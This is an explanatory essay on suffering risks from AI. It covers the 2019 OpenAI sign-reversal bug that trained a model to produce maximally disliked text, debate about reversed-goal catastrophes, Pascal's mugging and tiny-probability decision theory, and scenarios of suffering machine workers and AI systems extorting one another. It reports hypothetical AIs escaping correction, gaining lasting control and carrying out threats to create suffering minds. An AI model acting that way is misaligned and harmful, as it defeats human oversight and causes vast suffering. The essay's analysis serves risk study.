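Here β sets the size of the penalty. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. Normally that would have produced nonsense, because the model would have earned more by moving away from natural language. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The two reversals cancelled out for the penalty but not for the rating, leaving

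reward = −rating − β × distance

The model therefore learned to write fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. OpenAI had told its raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the training had finished. They suggested that the raters could have stopped it if they had had an alarm like the cord that lets any worker in a Toyota factory stop the production line.

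The incident shows that an ordinary coding error can make a system competently pursue the opposite of what its makers want, and that people can see the bad output and have no way to stop it. But it doesn't show that such an error would survive in a powerful agent. The model could only write text, it didn't resist correction, and its output was the worst possible only by the standards of a rating guide.

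In *likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a forum discussion of the incident, one commenter argues that for such a catastrophe to happen, the AI would have to be nearly perfect apart from the wrong sign, with an accurate description of human values and the ability to achieve its goals well. Another says that people would turn the AI off, as OpenAI did, because it would not learn fast enough to stop them. Others worry about a system that learns faster than expected, or about developers in a race who skip the checks.

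The second commenter is most confident about a blank-slate AI, which knows nothing when its training on the reversed goal begins. Today's language models, by contrast, learn a great deal about the world, and about what people fear, before their developers train them on human preferences. But preference training adjusts a model's behaviour gradually rather than giving it a finished goal to interpret literally. Developers would probably notice a reversed sign early if someone was watching.

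Errors other than a reversed sign could also cause a near miss. An AI that cares about minds but misunderstands happiness might fill galaxies with miserable minds. Or it might learn human values from the historical record and give too much weight to the wrong ones, such as those of some Victorian doctors who opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they thought it might cause improper dreams. Such errors could be harder to notice than a reversed sign, because most of what the AI did would look right.

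Yudkowsky proposed never giving an AI a complete description of human values, so that reversing its goal would not point it towards anything worse than death. That would be difficult with a language model, which is trained on many descriptions of torture. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that getting an AI's values closer to ours could make near misses more likely, even as it makes other disasters less likely.

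### Why most goals have no use for suffering people

Deliberate torment seems unlikely, mainly because very few goals call for it. An agent that wants paperclips, proofs or computing power gains nothing from keeping people alive in misery. People might be in its way, or it might want the material they are made of, so a badly chosen goal would probably lead to extinction or neglect.

We can estimate this by assuming that each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its probability, as in the weighting of the Legg-Hutter score. If suffering human minds take 200 more bits to describe than paperclips, the goal of creating such minds is 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, times less likely than the goal of making paperclips.

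But nobody picks an AI's goals at random. Developers train language models on human writing and then reward them for how they treat people, so most of the 200 bits are already in the system. For an AI that can represent human happiness, describing the opposite goal may take only one more bit. This removes the factor of 10⁶⁰, but it doesn't make cruelty likely, because developers are also trying to train the models to be helpful and kind. The probability of cruelty depends on how training fails, and nobody can work that out by counting possible goals.

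Another reply is that an agent that cared nothing for us could keep us as hostages to bargain with one that did. However, hostages are useful only while there is someone to bargain with, and often they only need to be kept alive, not made to suffer.

The argument also doesn't apply to suffering that is a by-product. An AI that makes paperclips has no use for suffering people, but it might have a use for billions of workers, and it would not care how they felt. So the argument is fairly good evidence that an AI wouldn't keep today's humans alive to torment them, but very little evidence that its machines wouldn't suffer.

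### Published estimates and why they differ

Few people have published a probability for any of this, and they estimated different things. The table includes an estimate of existential catastrophe (extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential) for comparison. That estimate comes from a database that has no category for suffering and that Michael Aird last updated in May 2020.

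| Who | Outcome | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotala and Gloor | Any s-risk | Comparable to extinction | A survey of possible causes |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | The worst s-risks | Much less likely than extinction | No direct evidence for them, and most agents have other aims |
| A commenter on *likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* | Catastrophe from a reversed goal | About 1 in 3,000, later cut to about 1 in 30,000 | The 2019 bug, then the argument that people would turn the system off |
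| Another commenter there | A blank-slate AI, already training on a reversed goal, kills everyone before anyone notices | Under 1 in a million | Such training usually teaches the AI nothing |
| Toby Ord, in Aird's database | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 | About 10 per cent | A 50 per cent chance of AI smarter than humanity, then a 20 per cent chance of losing control |

If s-risks are comparable in likelihood to extinction, and Ord is roughly right about AI, their probability is several per cent. That is over a thousand times the revised estimate for a reversed goal, but the two don't conflict, because Sotala and Gloor count s-risks from every cause and the commenter considered only one. The estimate of under one in a million applies only if the error has already happened, and it covers killing, not suffering.

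The estimates also rest on very little evidence. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Sotala said that nobody could really give a probability for s-risks, though he thought them plausible. He said some of his colleagues at the Foundational Research Institute believed extreme suffering might be more likely than extinction. The institute existed to reduce suffering, so it probably attracted people who already took the risk seriously. It later became the Center on Long-Term Risk, which now describes the worst cases in its guide as much less likely than extinction.

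Even for AI catastrophe in general, which far more people have studied, the estimates in Aird's database run from 0.05 to 50 per cent, though the lowest covers only one route to disaster. Aird warns that the estimates are not independent, because many of the people who made them had seen one another's figures. AI Impacts notes that many of these people called their numbers quick or unfinished, or said the numbers changed from day to day. The commenter who gave one in a million said he would not go lower because very small probabilities are strange and he wanted to be careful with them, so his figure partly reflects caution.

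By-products seem the most likely of these causes because they need no malice and have clear precedents, but they depend on machines being able to suffer. Cruel rulers also have precedents, though not on this scale. Nobody has seen powerful AI systems bargain with threats of this kind, so there is little to base an estimate on. A reversed goal seems the least likely because it requires developers to get almost everything else right and then miss an error they already know to look for.

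Careful people could still disagree widely about how likely suffering is as a by-product, because differences in their estimates for each condition multiply. Someone who gives each of the five conditions for suffering workers a 60 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets a total of about 8 per cent, while someone who gives each a 20 per cent chance gets about 0.03 per cent.

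## Judging tiny probabilities of enormous harm

A risk that someone might ignore because it is improbable can still have an enormous expected harm. If there is a 0.03 per cent chance that 10¹⁹ workers will suffer, the expected number of suffering workers is 3 × 10¹⁵, or 375,000 times the number of people alive today. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone should make decisions by multiplying like this. Even if they should, the result is only as accurate as the probability estimate, and small probabilities are hard to estimate.

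### Expected value and Pascal's mugging

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a house worth $300,000 has a 1 in 3,000 chance of burning down this year, the expected loss is $100. The rule has no lower limit on probability, so a large enough harm can outweigh everything else, however unlikely it is. For example, the Sun could power about 2 × 10²⁵ brain-equivalents. A one in 10¹⁵ chance that all of them suffer for a year counts as 2 × 10¹⁰ expected years of suffering, more than if everyone alive today suffered for two years.

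Yudkowsky named this problem after Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), he imagines a stranger who threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he is given five dollars. In this shorthand for huge numbers, one arrow means an ordinary power, so 3↑3 is 27. With two arrows, 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. A third arrow gives a tower of threes (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) 7.6 trillion layers high, and a fourth gives a vastly larger number.

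The threat is absurdly unlikely, but its expected harm is negligible only if its probability is as small as the number of victims is large. If each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's probability, as in the weighting of the Legg-Hutter score, naming 3↑↑↑↑3 lowers the threat's probability very little compared with the size of the number, which takes only a few characters to write. The number of victims can therefore grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

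*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story with smaller numbers. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers Pascal a trade: 10¹⁸ happy days for his wallet. Pascal values the money in the wallet at one happy day, and he thinks there is a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance that the mugger has magic powers and will use them as promised. The expected gain is 100 happy days minus the one he gives up, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

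Pascal could instead believe the mugger less the more he promises. The philosopher Peter Baumann (not the Baumann who classified s-risks) notes in *Counting on numbers* (2009) that Bostrom's Pascal already reasons this way about money. Pascal gives the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing back 100 livres and a much lower chance of bringing 20,000. But this helps only if the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows. If each tenfold increase in the promise divides its probability by only five, the expected gain doubles with each increase.

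Physical limits help a little because they cap the possible harm. All the matter in the reachable universe could support at most about 3 × 10⁹⁸ mind-years, which is far less than 3↑↑↑↑3. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky says that claims about the ordinary universe, with its 10⁸⁰ or so visible atoms, shouldn't raise the problem he had in mind. But his mugger avoids the limits by claiming powers from outside the universe.

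### Ways to refuse

One way to refuse the mugger is to put an upper limit on how bad an outcome can be. Suppose the limit is 100 units and each additional trillion victims adds half of what remains below it, so the first trillion adds 50 units, the second 25, and the third 12.5. A one in 10¹⁶ chance of any number of victims then has almost no expected badness.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) object that further years of bad life don't seem to become less bad as they add up. A limit on how much harm can count also makes our decisions depend on places we can't affect. If nine trillion victims already exist in distant galaxies, the next trillion adds only 0.1 units, so torturing a trillion people here would matter about 500 times less than if those galaxies were empty.

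Another way is to ignore any probability below some threshold, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. But any outcome can be split into smaller ones. A 50 per cent chance of ten more happy years covers countless slightly different ways those years might go, each with a tiny probability, and someone who ignored them all would ignore the ten years. Beckstead and Thomas revise the rule to ignore the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties, but they argue that this version still has implausible results.

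Ignoring risks below a threshold also fails when many people do it. If 10,000 people each ignore a separate one-in-two-million risk of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is about 0.5 per cent.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed assigning lower probabilities to claims of unusual influence. If a world contains X people and only one of them can decide everyone else's fate, a random person has a 1 in X chance of being that one. Multiplying that chance by X victims cancels X, so the mugger gains nothing by claiming more victims, and only his evidence matters.

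Yudkowsky objects that for large enough numbers, no evidence could be sufficient. Suppose the mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰) and tears open the sky to demonstrate his powers. Overcoming the penalty would take roughly 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence, but our eyes send the brain only about a million bits a second, so we would still have to disbelieve him. Yudkowsky finds this unsatisfactory but can't think of a better rule than Hanson's penalty combined with a penalty for complexity.

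The penalty is easier to overcome with evidence when the number of lives at stake is physically possible. Yudkowsky estimates that the humans who have lived so far had a prior probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸ of being in a position to decide the fate of 10⁸⁰ future lives, which would take only 226 bits of evidence to overcome. The penalty also applies only to influence over a harm, not to the harm itself. So someone can think it fairly likely that a superintelligence will cause vast suffering while thinking it very unlikely that their own five dollars will prevent it.

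### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain outcomes has at least one of three unattractive properties. They imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with a probability of 0.999, then a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 trades, the ticket offers 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability of less than one in 10²¹, so its owner will almost certainly die that night.

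On a *timid* theory, there is a point at which no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny drop in its probability. On a *reckless* theory, any sure benefit is worse than a chance at some large enough prize, however tiny the chance. An *intransitive* theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. If a theory isn't timid, a big enough increase in the prize always makes up for a small drop in probability. Starting from a sure benefit, a finite number of these drops can reach any probability above zero. If the theory is also transitive, the final gamble is better than the sure benefit, so the theory is reckless.

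The same argument works for suffering. A reckless person would accept a guaranteed year of torture to avoid a 1 in 10²¹ chance of being tortured for a sufficiently long time. A timid person might refuse to shorten a possible period of torture from a trillion years to one year if that made the torture 0.1 per cent more likely.

Physical limits would end the devil's offers early. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the ticket's chance of working by 0.1 per cent, so it takes only 98 trades to get from one year to 10⁹⁸ years, about the most that the reachable universe could support. The ticket then still has a 91 per cent chance of working. A devil who halved the probability each time could get it down to about 3 × 10⁻³⁰, but a halving is much easier to refuse than a 0.1 per cent drop. If known physics is right, the most tempting version of the paradox therefore doesn't arise, but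 the paradox remains unsolved because the limits themselves might be wrong.

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) accepts the reckless conclusion, which it calls *fanaticism*. Wilkinson's example is a choice between two ways to give away $2,000. One buys mosquito nets that will certainly save a life. The other pays for research that might let happy minds run forever using Freeman Dyson's plan, if the universe has the right structure, which Wilkinson notes it probably doesn't. A fanatic would fund the research even if it had one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of working.

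He argues that the alternatives are worse. People who reject fanaticism must let some decisions depend on events they can't affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt. They may also know that they would prefer the risky option whatever historians found about ancient India, yet be unable to prefer it until the historians report.

Wilkinson answers the objection that fanaticism is simply unbelievable by arguing that people judge small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. This is good evidence that people ignore risks they should care about, but weaker evidence about probabilities as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, because someone who wrongly ignores a 1 in 100 chance may still be right to ignore a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance.

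Fanaticism also has problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite reward above every finite one. They also argue that if people who are unsure which theory is right choose by expected utility across the theories, even a little belief in a reckless theory makes them act recklessly. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel replies in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) that people can set formal decision theory aside when it gives bad results, as they have done for most of history. They would still need some other way to decide.

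Each of these views has a serious drawback, and nobody has found a way to avoid all the drawbacks. But many real risks don't require a choice between the views. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the mugging objection doesn't apply when the people warning of a disaster think it fairly likely, as many who warn about AI do. Harder cases lie in between, such as the one in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, where the mugger claims no magic and relies only on the tiny chance that buying him a pint will affect humanity's long-term future.

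### When the argument itself may be wrong

Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, gives Pascal a friend who advises him to allow for mistakes in his own estimates. Scientists who estimate the risk of a disaster need the same advice. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the probability of a catastrophe X as

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

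where A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound. A safety study provides only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the study is right.

Suppose a study puts the risk at 10⁻²⁰. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a million chance of catastrophe if it does, then

P(X) = 10⁻²⁰ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁹

The answer is a hundred billion times the study's figure, and practically all of it comes from the chance of a flaw.

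A 1 in 1,000 chance that a scientific argument is flawed is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The flaw can be in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody had yet discovered radioactivity, which helps to keep the planet warm. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb expected at most 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out a reaction of lithium-7.

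According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist who had studied the safety of the Large Hadron Collider spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that it would make a dangerous black hole. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a number by itself. A safety study of an older collider used an argument of about 30 steps to estimate one risk at below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 0.3 per cent, which is over a million times the estimated risk.

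Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in its safety argument. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived similar natural collisions for billions of years, but any observer must live on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are. They corrected the calculation for this and still found a very low risk.

The formula's weak point is P(X|not A), which is usually a guess. If it were 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁶, the total in the example would be 10⁻¹⁵. The formula therefore shows that a figure like 10⁻²⁰ can't be trusted, but it can't supply a reliable replacement. A second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions helps much more, because both would have to fail. The later black-hole study gave three arguments: such holes would evaporate, any stable ones would carry an electric charge, and if both claims were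 wrong, dangerous holes would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

The formula also applies to physical limits. Calling something impossible sets P(X|A) to zero, but P(X) can still be above zero because the physics might be wrong.

### Detailed stories and long multiplications

Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less likely to be true. Judging the more detailed story to be more likely is called the *conjunction fallacy*. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, even though its scenario was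 only one of the ways the first could happen.

*Availability bias* is the tendency to judge an event likely because examples come easily to mind. A vivid description of a tortured mind is easy to remember, and a person who reads it several times may start to feel that such an outcome is more likely. Baumann outlines many s-risks briefly instead of describing one at length, so that readers don't mistake a memorable example for a typical one.

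We can't avoid the problem by believing only detailed stories of disaster, or by refusing to believe any. Nielsen points out that if people can describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence. Requiring a complete plan would therefore exclude any route that only a superintelligence could think of.

Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by breaking a prediction into many steps and multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent. Ten independent steps at 50 per cent each have about a 0.1 per cent chance of all happening. But suppose all ten depend on whether one indifferent AI system comes to run the economy, which has a 20 per cent chance of happening. If each step is 95 per cent likely when it does and 39 per cent likely when it doesn't, each still has an overall chance of about 50 per cent, but the chance of all ten is about 12 per cent,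 over a hundred times higher. A long list of steps can also mislead by leaving out other routes to the same outcome.

### Whether opposite outcomes cancel

A common answer to the mugger is that paying him might be as dangerous as refusing, because he might kill the simulated people only if you pay. Ord and colleagues use a similar argument against the worry that their formula would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Nobody knows of any way it could, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the expected harms balance.

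With enormous stakes, however, the chances of help and harm must be nearly equal to cancel out. Suppose paying has a 1.0 × 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ people and a 0.9 × 10⁻²⁰ chance of killing them. Paying still saves a billion lives in expectation. Yudkowsky worried that an AI that calculated such probabilities would find small differences like this one and let them control everything it did.

Treating two outcomes as equally likely is reasonable when we have no evidence that favours either. The mugger's word might count as evidence. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one reader says that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, and another replies that a man who opens with an outrageous and profitable claim gives us reason to distrust him. We can't even tell from these arguments which outcome is more likely.

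Outcomes with known mechanisms don't cancel in this way. A superintelligence might cause vast suffering or prevent it, and each possibility has its own causes, so we have to estimate the two probabilities separately. Even if the probabilities were equal, the outcomes wouldn't cancel for people who think no amount of happiness makes up for extreme suffering.

### A procedure

Someone who wants to judge a frightening scenario can put these points together as follows:

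1. State the outcome: who suffers, how many of them and for how long.
2. Check it against physics. If a limit forbids it, estimate the chance that the limit is wrong, and look for the nearest outcome that the limit allows.
3. Name a route from present resources in a few broad steps, without adding detail that only makes it vivid.
4. Name the cause: who would do this or let it happen, and why.
5. Give each step a range of probabilities, assuming that the earlier steps have happened, and allow for a flaw in the whole argument.
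6. Compare rival outcomes that the same route could lead to.
7. Ask what any action would change. An action matters only through the difference between the probability with it and the probability without it.

The procedure has no threshold below which a probability can be ignored. A lottery company can rely on odds of one in 14 million because it knows how the draw works, but a guess of one in 14 million about the aims of a future AI system isn't based on any comparable knowledge. If only guesswork separates 10⁻⁸ from 10⁻¹⁸, multiplying either figure by an enormous harm gives a result too unreliable to act on.

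The ranges in the three cases below are rough guesses that show how the arithmetic works.

### Endless torment of everyone who has ever lived

In this scenario, around 100 billion people would suffer forever. There would be enough energy for this, but if dark energy is constant, the suffering would eventually have to end, and missing information would make it impossible to include most of those people.

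Either obstacle could be weaker than it looks. Suppose there is a 0.1 to 10 per cent chance that dark energy fades in a way that allows endless computation. The argument about missing information is stronger, so suppose the chance of getting around it is between one in a million and one in 1,000.

The hardest part to explain is why an agent would want to torment every child who died in infancy. A tyrant with particular enemies would have no reason to, and neither would a believer in endless punishment for wrongdoers. Suppose the chance that an agent with this wish gains lasting control is between one in a billion and one in 10,000.

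Multiplying the three ranges gives a probability between 10⁻¹⁸ and 10⁻⁸. Because the harm is infinite, the expected harm is infinite at any probability above zero, even one in 10¹⁰⁰. The same technology could also give the dead happy lives forever, and people who want their dead relatives back generally want them to be happy. A fanatic would therefore have to weigh the infinite harm against an infinite good that seems more likely.

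It is also hard to find an action that would reduce this risk. Keeping cruel people away from unchecked power might, but there are already much stronger reasons to do that. The scenario shouldn't influence anyone's decisions. The closest outcome that physics allows is the torment of living or newly made people for a very long but finite time. That deserves more attention, because there is some historical evidence of how often cruel people gain power.

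### Mass suffering in computation

In this case, so many workers made of software or hardware suffer that their total suffering exceeds all the suffering in the Earth's history. This is physically possible. The suffering would be a by-product of automated industry, which companies are already trying to build. The table gives a probability range for each condition that Sotala and Gloor's suffering subroutines require, assuming that the conditions above it hold.

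| Condition | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| An agent or civilisation gains enormous resources | 10% | 70% |
| Its workers can suffer | 5% | 60% |
| Suffering makes them better or cheaper | 2% | 40% |
| Whoever is in charge won't pay for a painless version | 10% | 60% |
| Nobody changes this later | 20% | 70% |
| All five | 0.0002% | 7% |

Hardly anyone would choose the lowest figure in every row, or the highest. The geometric midpoint of the final range is about 0.04 per cent. A flaw in the argument could move an estimate of that size a long way in either direction, but the chance of a flaw doesn't dominate the result as it does for a figure like 10⁻²⁰.

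Machine workers might suffer, but they might also feel nothing or enjoy their work. If they feel nothing, a large effort to protect them would be wasted, so a small research effort to learn which machines can suffer should probably come first.

Suppose such research, and the rules that follow from it, lowered the probability by a tenth, from 0.04 to 0.036 per cent, a difference of one in 25,000. In Britain roughly one person in 40,000 dies on the roads each year, and drivers wear seat belts to reduce that risk. The risk here is similarly small but would have far more victims, so taking it seriously doesn't require fanaticism.

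One researcher among a thousand would account for only about one chance in 25 million. The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that people can reasonably ignore long shots because they don't live long enough for the gains to average out. Wilkinson replies that this is less convincing in ethics, since the world is shaped by the choices of a great many people, and the gains from a policy of taking good long shots can average out across all of them.

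A stronger objection is that nobody can predict the effects of today's research over thousands of years. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts the difficulty but replies that some near-term choices may lead to states that last a very long time. An action aimed at such a choice only has to work until the choice is made. The other option is to put later generations in a better position to act, since they will know more about what machines can feel.

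### A threat carried out between rival AI systems

In this scenario, one AI system threatens to create suffering minds, another refuses its demands, and the first carries out the threat on an astronomical scale. The number of victims depends on how many resources the threatening system controls and what share of them it is willing to use, and physics puts no useful limit on that number.

The route requires at least two powerful systems that can't simply overpower each other, at least one of which cares about suffering. The chance of that might be between 1 and 40 per cent. Given such a pair, the chance of this kind of threat might be 0.1 to 10 per cent, since trade, bluff and ordinary war are alternatives. The threatened system might then refuse, and the other carry out the threat, in 5 to 30 per cent of cases, with an astronomical number of victims in 1 to 50 per cent of those. On these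 assumptions, the overall chance is between about 5 in a billion and 0.6 per cent.

That range spans a factor of over a million, compared with about 35,000 for suffering workers. Factory farms and forced labour provide some evidence of how owners treat workers that can suffer. The nearest precedent for the threats is human extortion, which may be a poor guide to agents that can read each other's code. Quoting the middle of the range, about 0.0006 per cent, as an estimate would be a mistake.

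It is also unclear whether some actions would raise the probability or lower it. Training AI systems to refuse every threat could backfire if their rivals don't believe they will refuse. Making them care more about suffering should help to protect artificial workers, but it also lets a rival pressure them by threatening to cause suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk counts research into AI designs that are less prone to destructive conflict among the most robust ways to reduce s-risks. Researchers could at least test whether two present-day systems with opposed goals reach a deal or carry out their threats.
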